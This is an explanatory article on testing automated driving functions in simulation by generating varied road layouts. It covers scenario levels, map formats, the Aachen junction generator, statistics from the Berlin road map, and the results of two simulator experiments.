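# Varying road layouts systematically to find where automated driving functions fail

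## Scenario-based testing and the role of the road

An automated driving function is the software that drives a vehicle. It combines sensor data with a map, plans a path, and steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. Its makers have to show that it is safe before it goes on public roads. Much of their evidence comes from simulation, where they can repeat a driving situation exactly and let the vehicle crash without hurting anyone. Most simulated tests vary the traffic around the vehicle, but a smaller number vary the road. For these, engineers write a template of a curve or junction with ranges in place of fixed values, and a program generates many maps from it. The function drives the same task on each map, and engineers compare the scores to find which road shapes cause trouble.

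### Why test kilometres cannot prove safety

Fatal accidents are too rare for a manufacturer to prove safety by driving a very long way and counting accidents. On German motorways, human drivers cover about 662 million km between fatal accidents, and a single accident-free stretch of that length proves little, because a worse driver might also get through it by luck.

ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any part breaking, contains a formula for the shortest acceptable test distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives it as τ = −ln(α) / A, where τ is the distance the vehicle must drive without a hazardous event, A is the highest acceptable number of such events per kilometre, and α is the accepted probability that a vehicle exceeding A passes by luck. With α at 5%, −ln(α) is about 3. If A is the fatal accident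 rate of human drivers, the vehicle therefore has to drive about three times the average distance between their fatal accidents without having one. On motorways, this is about 2 billion km.

Good vehicles often fail such a strict test. One with half the human accident rate would still have 1.5 fatal accidents on average over 2 billion km, and would complete the distance without any in only about 22% of attempts. A longer test can allow a few accidents and separates good vehicles from bad ones more reliably. *Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description* (Becker, Ruß and colleagues, 2020) quotes a published estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for a motorway pilot. Over that distance, a vehicle as safe as a human driver would have ten fatal accidents on average, and one twice as safe would have five. Even then, the safer vehicle would have only about a 50%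 chance of passing.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of a thousand times the safety of a human driver and calculates that demonstrating it would take 30 billion miles (about 48 billion km) of driving. Developers would have to drive the full distance again whenever they changed the code, because the change might have introduced a new failure.

Distance is also a poor guide to the situations a vehicle has encountered. If most test miles come from the same quiet highways, their "per mile value" quickly falls (*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, 2022). The vehicle also drives the same few curves on every trip.

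### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

In scenario-based testing, engineers select situations that matter for safety, build each one and run it, mostly in simulation, instead of counting the distance driven. Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023) report in *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* that an EU implementing regulation in force since 5 August 2022 requires testers to use a minimum set of traffic scenarios where these are relevant to the function's operational design domain. This domain covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the function is meant to work.

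A scene is a snapshot of the road and everything on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with criteria for passing and failing. The vocabulary for describing scenarios at different levels of detail comes from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). The paper proposes three levels because safety experts need plain language to argue about a hazard, while a simulator requires numerical values, and no single notation serves both. A right turn at a T-junction can illustrate the three levels.

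A functional scenario is a description in words. For the right turn it might read: the vehicle approaches a T-junction along the stem of the T and turns right, every road has one lane in each direction, and there is no other traffic.

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each parameter a range. Konthala, Becker and Eckstein (2024), in *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function*, vary the angle between the roads from 35° to 135°, the lane width from 3.5 to 4.2 m, and the junction gap from 5 to 30 m. The junction gap is the distance from the point where the roads would cross to the edge of the junction.

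A logical scenario may also contain a probability distribution for each parameter. With a range alone, a junction angle of 40° would be as likely as one of 90°. In *Simulative Performance Analysis of an AD Function with Road Network Variation*, Becker, Küppers and Eckstein (2023) draw the angle in one set of tests from a normal distribution with a mean of 90° and a standard deviation of 11.46°, so about two thirds of the generated junctions have angles between 79° and 101°.

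A logical scenario can rule out combinations of values that make no sense. For example, lanes must have the same width where two pieces of road join end to end.

A concrete scenario has one fixed value for every parameter, such as an angle of 72°, a gap of 15 m and lanes 3.6 m wide. Simulators can only run concrete scenarios. Because the parameter ranges in a logical scenario are continuous, it contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, and testers have to choose which ones to run.

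Later authors have refined the scheme. Schütt and colleagues include a fourth level, the machine-readable abstract scenario, between the functional and logical levels. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix trajectories. This distinction is useful for testing road shape, because the angle, gap and lane width must be fixed while the vehicle's path through the junction, which the engineers want to examine, stays open.

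### The six layers of a scenario

Unlike the nearly empty T-junction above, a real one has buildings, parked cars, rain and traffic lights, and testers need an agreed way to classify them. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) gives the reference version of the scheme that most of this research uses.

| Layer | Contents | At the T-junction |
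|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | Course, links and elevation of roads, surface, markings, permanent signs and lights | The angle, the lane width, a stop line |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails, street lamps | A hedge that hides the main road |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, temporary markings, fallen trees | Cones that narrow the lane |
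| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians and animals, whether moving or not | A cyclist crossing, a parked van |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy surfaces | Low sun |
| 6. Digital information | States of traffic lights, radio messages, network coverage | A message from an approaching car |

Scholtes and colleagues compare the model to a board game in which layers 1 to 3 are the board, layer 4 holds the players, and layers 5 and 6 hover above and affect both. Layers 1 to 3 stay constant during a scenario, and only the layers from 4 upward can change over time. A tree therefore belongs to layer 2 while it stands beside the road, layer 4 while it falls, and layer 3 once it lies across the lane. A traffic light belongs to two layers at once, because its post is part of the road layer and its current colour is digital information.

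The model began with four layers and reached six in PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving on motorways. Motorways have parallel lanes and wide curves, which leave little to vary in the road, and the project concentrated on layer 4. Research on other roads has largely kept that emphasis. Konthala and colleagues find that safety research has dealt mainly with layers 3 to 5 and has neglected road geometry. Their own work addresses this gap, which gave them a reason to stress it, but a survey by Schütt and colleagues, who work at a different institute, supports their finding. Many of the generation methods in the survey alter layer 4, and those that start from recorded driving mostly leave the recorded road unchanged. The main exception is methods that build a scenario from scratch, some of which generate a road first.

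This habit leaves out a lot in cities. Layer 1 determines where and how a vehicle can drive. A planner that handles every cut-in on a straight road may still swing wide in a tight turn, even with no other road users nearby.

### One road, two map formats

To vary the road, engineers need to describe it in a file. OpenDRIVE is the standard format for road networks in driving simulators. ASAM (2026), the standards body that maintains it, released version 1.9.0 on 19 May 2026. Every road in an OpenDRIVE file has a reference line, a curve that runs along the road. The lanes and the elevation profile attach to this line. A point on the road has two coordinates, the distance s along the line and the sideways offset t from it. Inside a junction, short connecting roads join each way in to each way out, so the right turn at the T-junction has its own connecting road.

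The reference line consists mainly of straight lines, arcs, spirals and cubic polynomials. Curvature, which is one divided by the radius, is zero on a straight line, constant on an arc, and changes steadily along a spiral. ASAM's *Introduction to geometries* recommends a spiral between a straight line and an arc to avoid jumps in curvature. A vehicle's sideways acceleration equals its speed squared times the curvature. If a straight line ran directly into an arc of 50 m radius, the sideways acceleration of a vehicle following it at 50 km/h would jump from zero to 3.9 m/s². A map generator that leaves out the spirals would make any driving function look rough.

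Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues (2019) explain in *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* that OpenDRIVE covers the first three layers, while a companion standard, OpenSCENARIO, describes traffic and environmental conditions. However, an OpenDRIVE file describes a concrete road, with a number for every quantity. In 2020, Becker and colleagues found no standard format for a logical road that was easy to use and that a tool could translate into OpenDRIVE, so they wrote their own format and a generator for it.

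The OpenSCENARIO language now lets users state constraints that a road must meet, and a tool then either searches existing maps for a match or creates a synthetic map (ASAM, *Abstract road network*). The language does not yet implement geometric constraints on junctions, so it has no built-in way to request a T-junction with an angle between 35° and 135°.

The simulator and the driving function often cannot read the same file. OpenDRIVE stores a road as continuous formulas, which are exact and compact, but a function that plans a path usually takes a dense series of points as input. Lanelet2, a map format and software library for automated driving, stores lane boundaries in that form, together with links to the traffic rules that apply and to the lanes a vehicle can reach next. According to *Generation of Training Data from HD Maps in the Lanelet2 Framework* (2024), Lanelet2 is the default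 map format in most datasets for planning and prediction.

Sampling loses some accuracy. With points 5 m apart on a curve of 12 m radius, a straight line between neighbouring points deviates from the curve by up to 26 cm, so tight curves need closely spaced points.

A single generated road may exist in several versions. In the 2023 experiments, Becker and colleagues converted each OpenDRIVE map twice, once into the format of their simulator, CarMaker, and once into Lanelet2 for the driving function. Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, uses its own map formats. To connect it to CarMaker, *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) first removes the OpenDRIVE elements that Apollo cannot handle, then builds a base map and derives two more maps from it, one for finding routes and one for display. Each conversion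 can introduce differences between the simulated road and the planner's map, and a vehicle that leaves its lane because of such a difference reveals a fault in the tool chain.

### Coverage and the explosion of combinations

Testers cannot run infinitely many concrete scenarios, so they need a measure of how much they have tested. Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised. The set may consist of situations, combinations of parameter values or map features, and a coverage figure means little unless the set is specified.

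If engineers test every combination of parameter values in a logical scenario, the number of runs grows very fast with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, the T-junction's three parameters give 1,000 maps, which a single computer finishes in 17 hours at one minute per run. Ten parameters give ten billion scenarios, which would take the same computer about 19,000 years. Even with only five values per parameter, ten parameters give 9.8 million scenarios and more than 18 years of computing. Traffic adds further combinations. Weber, Frerichs and Eberle, in *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, cite a count of about 8 × 10²³ combinations for one functional scenario in which another car cuts in ahead.

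Testing every combination is thus as infeasible as driving billions of kilometres, so scenario-based testing depends on choosing the right scenarios. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) converts the required test distance into an equivalent number of scenarios and compares it with the number that simulation could handle. The two differed by about a factor of ten, far less than the raw count of combinations suggests, though the result depends on assumptions about simulation and on having a representative catalogue of scenarios.

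The way to save the most runs is to vary one parameter at a time and hold the rest constant, as Becker and colleagues did in 2023. Ten parameters with ten values each then need only 91 runs. Such tests miss any failure that requires two causes together, as when a function copes with a narrow lane or a tight curve alone but fails when they are combined. Pairwise testing, which tries every pair of values from different parameters at least once, lies between this method and testing every combination.

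Testing every point on a grid still leaves the space between the points untested. Schütt and colleagues describe experiments by Mori and others in which a finer grid reduced the error in predicting how a neural network for perception behaves between the tested points, but only down to a certain spacing, after which isolated outliers kept the error from falling further. Some failures are unavoidable, because no software can drive a curve tighter than the vehicle's turning circle, and testers have to identify such cases so that they don't count them against the function.

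### The loop from template to weak spot

The experiments that vary the road share one procedure. Engineers write a road template and choose ranges for its parameters. A program picks values from these ranges, generates the maps and converts them into the formats that the simulator and the driving function require. The function then drives the same task on every map, such as a right turn from the stem of a T-junction, while the simulator records how the vehicle moves and whether it arrives.

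Each run gets a score, often a performance indicator that compares a measured quantity with a reference value. Becker and colleagues use a reference value of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration, so a vehicle that stays below it scores well. The engineers then compare the scores across the road parameters. Because traffic and weather are constant or absent, a drop in the score suggests that the road caused it. If the vehicle makes the right turn smoothly at 90° but starts to cross the centre line below 60°, sharp angles are a weak spot, and the engineers can generate more maps around 60° to find the angle at which the failures begin.

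## Making many maps from one road description: the Aachen generator

Changing the angle of a junction by hand in an OpenDRIVE file is slow. When one arm rotates, the turning lanes that use it need new start points, headings and radii, and the file for an ordinary crossroads has 870 lines. In 2020, engineers could either rebuild a real road from recorded data, which left little to vary, or assemble one piece by piece in a graphical editor. Neither method suited testers who wanted hundreds of maps that differ in one or two quantities, so Becker and colleagues at the Institute for Automotive Engineering of RWTH Aachen University wrote a generator for them. Its input for the same crossroads has 32 lines. In another example, the descriptions of two T-junctions differ by only two characters, although the junctions have different main-road radii and only one has extra lanes for left turns.

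### A road as a graph of its curvature

The input is short because the user states each fact once. An OpenDRIVE file gives every line, arc and spiral its own start point and heading, although both follow from the element before it. The Aachen input lists only the elements and their sizes. A line needs a length, an arc needs a length and a radius, and a spiral needs a length and the radius at each end. The sequence of elements defines how curvature changes with distance along the road.

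The graph, one start point and one start heading determine the whole course of the road. Curvature κ is the rate at which the heading changes, so the heading φ at distance s is the start heading plus the area under the graph up to s, or φ(s) = φ₀ + ∫κ ds. The position at s is the start point plus the integral of cos φ ds in the x direction and of sin φ ds in the y direction. These integrals are simple for lines and arcs but have no closed solution for spirals, so the generator approximates them there with a power series. It then writes the start point and heading of every element into the OpenDRIVE file.

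A right-angle bend might consist of a 30 m spiral, an arc of 50 m radius and another 30 m spiral. The arc's curvature is 1/50, or 0.02 per metre. Curvature changes linearly along each spiral, so each one turns the road by 30 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.3 radians, or about 17°. A right angle is 1.57 radians, so the arc has to turn the road by the remaining 0.97 radians, which takes 48.5 m. To lengthen the straight before this bend, an engineer changes one number, and the generator moves everything after the straight.

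Becker and colleagues also require the curvature to be continuous along a road. This rule lets a user join whole segments by naming the two ends that meet, because the generator works out the position and heading of the second segment from the first. The 2020 version accepts a joint only where the curvature is zero, so segments always meet where the road is straight.

The generator can also close the gap between two loose road ends with a spiral, an arc and another spiral. No formula gives the right lengths and radius directly, so the generator searches for them numerically. The resulting loops are useful for endurance runs, in which simulated traffic circulates without leaving the map.

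The generator adds lanes last. The width of each lane is a cubic polynomial of the distance along the road. A new turning lane has to start with zero width, end with full width w₀, and run parallel to the road at both ends. These four conditions determine the four coefficients and give w = w₀(3u² − 2u³), where u is the distance from the start of the widening divided by the widening's total length.

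### Cutting out and filling a junction

The input describes each road of a junction in its own coordinates. The user picks one road as the reference and specifies how far along each road the meeting point lies and the angle between the roads. The tool's manual, ika RWTH Aachen's *Input file format*, distinguishes main roads, which the generator cuts in two at the meeting point, from access roads, which it attaches there. A main road and one access road make a T-junction, and a second access road makes it a crossroads, whose side arms need not line up.

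The generator puts the meeting point at the origin, with the reference road running along the x-axis there. It shifts the other road so that its meeting point is also at the origin, and rotates it by the chosen angle. Next it clears the junction area by cutting a length set by the user, the junction gap, from each arm. If the cut falls in the middle of an arc or a spiral, the generator shortens that element.

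It then fills the hole with a connecting road for each permitted movement:

1. It takes the point A where a lane enters the junction area and the point B where the matching lane leaves it.
2. It extends the road's direction at A forwards and the direction at B backwards until the two lines cross.
3. If A and B are at different distances from the crossing point, it adds a straight piece on the longer side to make up the difference.
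4. It joins the remaining two points with an arc.

Because the arc touches both lines at the same distance d from the crossing point, its radius is d / tan(β/2), where β is the change in heading during the turn. The paper has an equivalent formula based on the distance between the arc's ends.

Under this formula, the junction angle strongly affects the turn's radius and the speed at which a vehicle can drive it. With a gap of 15 m on both arms, and ignoring the sideways offset of the lanes, a 90° turn has a radius of 15 m, a sharper 120° turn 8.7 m, and a gentler 60° turn 26 m. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², a vehicle can take these turns at about 24, 18 and 32 km/h respectively. An engineer who varies only the angle therefore also varies the radius, and would have to adjust the gap to separate the two effects.

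The connecting roads contain no spirals, so the curvature jumps where an arc begins. Becker and colleagues argue that this does not matter at low speed, but even at 20 km/h a vehicle's sideways acceleration jumps to 2.1 m/s² when it enters an arc with a 15 m radius.

For a roundabout, the generator uses a circle as the reference road and attaches the approach roads at chosen positions and angles. Becker and colleagues checked the finished files against the formal rules of OpenDRIVE, opened selected maps in three programs, and made sure a vehicle could drive through them.

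### Replacing numbers with random variables

The 2020 tool needed a fixed number for every quantity, so users had to supply a separate input for each map. *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis* (Becker, Geller and Eckstein, 2022) added a program that reads a template with named variables, draws values for them, and calls the generator as many times as the user asks.

The template allows three types of variable. A normal variable has a mean and a standard deviation, a uniform variable has a minimum and a maximum, and a linearly dependent variable has an equation that refers to other variables. The documentation by ika RWTH Aachen includes a normal variable with a mean of 1.57 and a standard deviation of 0.12. If these values are in radians, the mean is about 90° and the standard deviation about 7°.

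Dependent variables are necessary because random values can break a road network. Suppose an engineer wants two junctions joined by a road that bends through exactly 90°, and wants to vary the radius of the bend. If the program changes the radius from 50 m to 40 m and leaves the lengths in the earlier example alone, the road turns through 112° and the second junction ends up in the wrong place. The total turn of a spiral, an arc and a second spiral is

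Δφ = (κ₁/2) l₁ + κₐ lₐ + (κ₂/2) l₂

where l₁, lₐ and l₂ are the three lengths, κₐ is the curvature of the arc, and κ₁ and κ₂ are the curvatures that the two spirals reach where they meet it. The terms are the areas of two triangles and a rectangle under the curvature graph. With spirals of equal length l and an arc of radius R, a 90° bend requires an arc length of πR/2 − l. This is a linear function of R, so a dependent variable can express it. For a radius of 40 m, the program shortens the arc from 48.5 m to 32.8 m and the bend stays at 90°.

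### What the map of Berlin supplies

To find realistic distributions for the random variables, Becker and colleagues analysed roads in Berlin. They used HERE HD Map, a commercial map that stores lane shapes to the centimetre, because OpenStreetMap and Google Maps are less precise. They processed 49 map tiles covering 183.75 km². Their program found the junctions, counted two arms as one continuous road if the angle between them was between 150° and 210°, and sorted the junctions by type. It found 1,379 X-junctions and 5,131 T-junctions.

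The distance from the centre of a junction to the start of its turning lanes is roughly normally distributed and grows with the number of lanes. For arms with two or three lanes, the distribution peaks at about 7 m. Angles at T-junctions cluster around 90° and 180°, as expected. The mean angle at Berlin's X-junctions is 90.02°, but it would be about 90° in any city because the four angles of an X-junction always add up to 360°. The spread of the angles is more informative, but the paper shows it only as a histogram.

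The 44,265 lanes inside the Berlin junctions are 3.66 m wide on average. A similar analysis of Aachen, a much smaller city, gave 3.54 m. Becker and colleagues find the difference plausible for a metropolis, and both values are close to the 3.5 m in German road-building guidelines. The Berlin histogram has a sharp peak at exactly 3.5 m, and they suspect that some of these lanes were never measured and that the map stores a default value for them. If so, real lane widths vary more than the histogram suggests, and the difference between the two cities may partly reflect how many lanes the mapmakers measured in each.

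The curvature of the turning lanes has a similar problem. Right turns are tighter than left turns, as expected where people drive on the right, but some lanes have a maximum curvature above 0.5 per metre, or a radius of less than 2 m. No car can drive such a turn. The authors attribute these values to curves that the map stores with too few points. A tester who sampled directly from the raw data would generate impossible junctions.

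The tiles may not represent the whole city either. They contain about 35 junctions per square kilometre. *Urban road networks* (Chan, Donner and Lämmer, 2011), which covers 20 large German cities using a 2005 navigation map, reports 19,931 junctions in Berlin, or 22 per square kilometre. The two studies processed their maps differently, but a gap this large suggests that the tiles come mostly from the denser parts of the city.

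### How rarely a normal distribution produces a sharp junction

Sampling from a realistic distribution gives mostly ordinary roads. In one set of their 2023 driving tests, Becker and colleagues drew junction angles from a normal distribution with a mean of 90° and a standard deviation of 11.46°. An angle of 45° is 3.93 standard deviations below the mean, so only about 4 in 100,000 sampled angles are that small. A tester would need about 23,000 maps on average to get one junction of 45° or less, which takes 16 days of computing at one minute per run. A set of 1,000 maps has about a 4% chance of containing one.

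The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tails, the part that a map of one city describes worst. The standard deviation of 11.46° equals 0.2 radians, a round number that looks more like a choice than a fit to data. Chan and colleagues measured how far each angle between neighbouring roads lies from the nearest multiple of 90°. For Berlin, the average works out to about 14°, compared with about 9° for the normal distribution above.

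They also found that a stretched exponential describes the angles reasonably well. Its probability is proportional to exp(−|deviation/τ|^α), where τ sets the width and α the shape. The normal distribution has α = 2, and smaller values of α make large deviations more common. Chan and colleagues did not estimate α. With α = 1 and the same average deviation of 9°, about 360 junctions in 100,000 would have an angle below 45°, about 85 times as many as under the normal distribution.

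Testers can avoid the problem by choosing a different distribution. Becker and colleagues sampled two further sets around 45° and 135°, and Konthala and colleagues spread their values evenly between 35° and 135°.

| Distribution of the junction angle | Share of maps below 45° |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean 90°, standard deviation 11.46° | 0.004% |
| Even spread from 35° to 135° | 10% |
| Normal, mean 45°, standard deviation 5.73° | 50% |

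Suppose a driving function fails at every junction below 45° and at no other. With evenly spread angles, the failure rate is 10%, which exposes the weakness at once but greatly overstates how often the function would fail in a city. With normally distributed angles, most sets of 1,000 maps contain no failures. To estimate the risk on real roads, a tester can measure the failure rate for each range of angles on evenly spread maps and weight it by how common that range is. The estimate is still uncertain because the weights depend on the tail of the distribution. In this example, it is either 4 or 360 failures per 100,000 junctions, depending on which curve the tester trusts.

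### Generators that aim for unusual junctions

JunctionArt, a generator from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the carmaker Ford, is meant to produce more odd junctions than a real city has. *Procedural Generation of High-Definition Road Networks for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Muktadir, Jawad and colleagues, 2023) begins its case with a boulder in Yosemite Valley that five Teslas on autopilot had hit by July 2021. A two-lane, one-way road splits there, and in the crash the paper describes, the software detected the split too late and drove straight on.

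The accidents show that an unusual road can cause the same failure repeatedly. They are weaker evidence for testing with generated maps, because the software failed to detect the split. A test that gives the driving function a perfect map of the lanes, as the Aachen tests do, would not reproduce that failure.

A better argument for rare roads is that a junction with a rare layout can still be busy. Under the normal distribution above, about one of Berlin's 19,931 junctions would have an angle below 45°, and thousands of vehicles might cross it every day.

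JunctionArt starts from a few lines that mark where major roads should run. It places points along these lines and connects them with more roads, choosing at random between parallel, perpendicular and irregular connections. It assigns up to three lanes in each direction and builds a junction wherever roads meet. The surrounding network therefore determines a junction's shape, whereas users of the Aachen tool specify it directly. JunctionArt's junctions have three to seven arms, but in the German data of Chan and colleagues, only 285 of 94,667 junctions (0.3%) have five or more.

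To judge the results, Muktadir and colleagues generated 10,000 junctions on two-lane roads and 10,000 on roads with random numbers of lanes. For each approach to a junction, they calculated how wide a view the vehicle needs to see all the other roads, how tight the sharpest turn is, and how far the other roads bend away from the line of sight. They combined the three into one score from 0 to 1, with half the weight on the sharpest turn. Almost half of the approaches scored above 0.5, which they call very complex. This threshold comes from their own rule of thumb, and they did not run a driving function on the maps, so the score reflects the difficulty they expect.

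JunctionArt also discards maps with extremely sharp turns. It needed 302 attempts to produce 50 valid networks of 5 by 5 km with random lane numbers. Even so, the largest maps took less than three minutes each. The check removes roads that nobody could build, but it may also remove some of the rare shapes the tool is meant to generate.

Muktadir and colleagues criticise earlier generators, including the Aachen tool, for not varying both the curvature and the total angle of the turning lanes in a junction. But a user of the Aachen tool can vary both by changing the gap together with the angle, as the formula for the turning radius shows. The criticism applies more when testers vary one parameter at a time.

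Roundabouts raise the same issue. Ikram, Muktadir and Whitehead (2023), in *Procedural Generation of Complex Roundabouts for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, observe that generators often attach approach roads only at right angles and make the ring a perfect circle, while real rings are often slightly irregular. Their method takes the positions, headings and lane numbers of the approach roads and fits a circle between them. It divides the circle into short pieces, because OpenDRIVE allows roads to connect only at their ends, and shifts the points between the pieces with smooth random noise. The curvature then changes as the vehicle drives round, so it must keep correcting its steering.

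The method can also build turbo roundabouts, whose spiral lanes keep drivers from changing lanes inside the ring. The evaluation covers the shapes of the generated roundabouts but does not include any driving. The Aachen tool already accepts approach roads at any angle, but its ring is always a circle.

Later work has aimed for more variety. In *RoadGen*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) connect eight types of parameterised road component into complete networks, because they considered earlier tools limited to single components or networks of simple ones. The generator in the Xi'an experiment, described below, instead builds roads of graded difficulty.

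Unusual roads are better for finding faults, because each run is more likely to reveal something new. Developers also need typical roads for a safety case, where they have to state how often failures will occur. A template with explicit distributions can serve both purposes if the tester knows which parameters to push towards their extremes. JunctionArt may produce a difficult combination that nobody thought to specify, but its users have less control over the roads it generates and more trouble tracing a failure to a single cause.

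### What the generator leaves out

The Aachen maps are flat. OpenDRIVE can store a road's height and sideways tilt, but the Aachen input format has no field for either, and neither the 2023 tests nor those of Konthala and colleagues considered elevation. On a 6% downhill slope, gravity alone accelerates a vehicle at about 0.6 m/s², so a function that brakes smoothly on a flat map may reach the same junction too fast. Flat maps also have no crests to hide the road ahead, no banked curves and no ramps.

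Junctions in the documented format have three or four arms, and the Berlin analysis left out roundabouts and motorway exits. The developers listed nested junctions and roadside objects as future work. Konthala and colleagues want better support for roads that widen or gain lanes.

The template draws normal and uniform variables independently unless the user links them with an equation, but real road features tend to be correlated. In Berlin, for example, larger junctions have more lanes. A user who draws junction size and lane count separately will generate large junctions with few lanes, and small ones with many, more often than they occur in Berlin.

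## Driving the generated roads: the Aachen experiments

The Aachen group drove an automated driving function over its generated maps in two experiments. Becker and colleagues presented the first, with 120 runs, in Lisbon in May 2023. Konthala and colleagues presented the second, with 1,460 road variations, in Cape Town that November. Both experiments tested whether the shape of the road alone changes how well the function drives. They used a prototype from the Institute for Automotive Engineering, which its developers had also tried in a test vehicle.

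### 120 runs in CarMaker

CarMaker, a commercial simulator, calculates in detail how a car responds to steering, accelerating and braking. In the first experiment, it sent the function the car's position, speed and acceleration, along with a list of surrounding objects. The function used this information and a Lanelet2 map to plan a path, then returned a steering angle and an acceleration, which CarMaker applied to the simulated car. An ideal sensor model replaced the cameras and radar, so the experiment tested planning and control. A function that misreads worn lane markings on real roads could still do well.

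Becker and colleagues wrote two road templates. The first is a straight road with two lanes in each direction that leads into a curve. The second is a T-junction, where the car starts on the stem and turns right. There is no other traffic. They varied two parameters on each template, one at a time. For each parameter, they used three normal distributions and drew ten maps from each.

| Varied parameter | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Held constant |
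|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve radius | 12 ± 0.5 m | 20 ± 1 m | 30 ± 1 m | Lane width 3.25 m |
| Lane width on the curve | 3.0 ± 0.05 m | 3.25 ± 0.1 m | 3.75 ± 0.1 m | Radius 50 m |
| Junction angle | 45 ± 5.7° | 90 ± 11.5° | 135 ± 5.7° | Junction gap 15 m |
| Junction gap | 15 ± 1 m | 20 ± 1 m | 30 ± 1 m | Angle 90° |

Each cell shows the mean and standard deviation. The values come from road-building guidelines and analyses of real roads, such as the Berlin analysis. However, even the smallest mean junction gap is more than twice the 7 m typical in Berlin.

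A control program loaded each map, gave the function its destination and began scoring when the car first moved. It stopped the run and recorded a failure if the car hit something, left the drivable area or stood still for too long.

### The performance indicators

Each run was also scored on how smoothly the car drove, with a score of 1 or more counting as good. If the score is the reference value divided by the measured value, a car whose sideways acceleration peaks at 2.4 m/s² scores 1.25 and one that peaks at 4 m/s² scores 0.75. Several of the scores concern jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt.

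| Measured quantity | Reference value, 2023 | Reference value, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Sideways jerk | 5 m/s³ | 5 m/s³ |
| Forward acceleration | Varies with speed | 2 m/s² |
| Braking | Varies with speed | 3.5 m/s² |
| Forward and braking jerk | Varies with speed | 5 m/s³ |
| Final distance from the destination | 0.5 m | Not stated |
| Share of time standing still | Not stated | Not used |

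The second experiment used a scale from 0 to 1, so a car gained nothing extra by staying far below a reference value.

The two sideways limits come from ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), the ISO 11270 standard for lane keeping assistance. It covers systems that help a human driver stay in lane on highways and requires them to work at speeds between 20 and 30 m/s (72 to 108 km/h). The limits apply to the sideways movement that the system itself causes, with jerk averaged over half a second. The reference values for speeding up and braking come from ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), a standard for adaptive cruise control that also addresses highway driving.

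At 72 km/h, a car reaches a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² in a curve with a radius of 133 m. The curves in the first experiment are much tighter, with radii between about 11 and 50 m. In turns this tight, the limits are a convention for comfort. A score below 1 means that passengers get a rough ride, but the car may still be safe.

### What the first experiment found

Becker and colleagues took each indicator's lowest value in each run and averaged these values over the ten runs of a set. On the curved road, a larger radius improved the scores for sideways acceleration, sideways jerk and braking, and left the others almost unchanged. This is expected, because a car that keeps its sideways acceleration within a on a curve of radius R can drive no faster than v = √(aR). To stay within 3 m/s², a car has to slow to about 22 km/h on a 12 m radius, 28 km/h on 20 m and 34 km/h on 30 m.

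Lane width had a much smaller effect. The chart comparing all indicators showed no visible difference, but sideways jerk scores were better in the two sets with narrower lanes than in lanes of 3.75 m. Becker and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the function corrects its position more often in a wide lane to stay in the middle.

At the T-junction, the sideways scores improved as the angle increased. A smaller angle makes the right turn sharper, because the car's heading changes by 180° minus the junction angle. Under the generator's rule for fitting arcs, and ignoring the sideways offset of the lanes, angles of 45°, 90° and 135° give turns with radii of about 6, 15 and 36 m, so varying the angle also varies the radius. Braking scored better at the sharp angles. Becker and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that the function can plan narrow curves better.

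The junction gap made no clear difference, which is harder to explain. At an angle of 90°, a gap of 15, 20 or 30 m produces a turn with a radius of about the same length as the gap. The curve tests used nearly the same radii, and larger radii improved the scores there. The function may drive through junctions at a low, nearly constant speed and enter curves faster, but the paper reports no speeds to confirm this.

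Some of the sideways jerk at junctions comes from the map, because the generator's turns have no spirals. A car entering an arc of 15 m radius at 20 km/h needs 2.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If it builds this up in less than about 0.4 seconds, its average jerk exceeds the reference value of 5 m/s³. A function that follows such a map faithfully scores worse than one that cuts the corner slightly.

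In some T-junction runs, the car stopped short of its destination or overshot it, which Becker and colleagues attribute to the route planner. They mention no other failures. Ten runs per set are too few to rule failures out, because a function that fails on one map in ten still has a 35% chance of completing ten maps in a row. Becker and colleagues describe their results only as tendencies and want more parameters and wider ranges.

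### 1,460 road variations in CARLA

For the second experiment, Konthala and colleagues replaced the commercial tools with open-source ones. They used the CARLA simulator to test a driving function of the same design as in the first experiment, and again supplied its map in Lanelet2 format. They added a third template, the complex road, by joining a T-junction and a curve. All roads had one lane in each direction. They spread the parameter values evenly across wide ranges, with curve radii from 50 to 500 m, whereas in the first experiment they had clustered the values around three means.

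A run succeeded if the car reached its destination and stopped there. Konthala and colleagues limited how often the program could repeat a failed run, but do not state the limit or explain how they counted a run that succeeded on a later attempt. If such runs counted as successes, the results leave out failures that occur only some of the time.

The mean score over all indicators was 0.816 on the T-junction, 0.737 on the curved road and 0.605 on the complex road. On the curved road, the function scored 0.832 on right curves and 0.665 on left curves, about 20% less. Six runs on left curves failed, and none on right curves did.

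The T-junction runs went well in both directions. The function performed best at a junction angle of 60° when turning left and 120° when turning right. In both cases the car's heading changes by 60°, because a left turn changes it by the junction angle and a right turn by 180° minus that angle.

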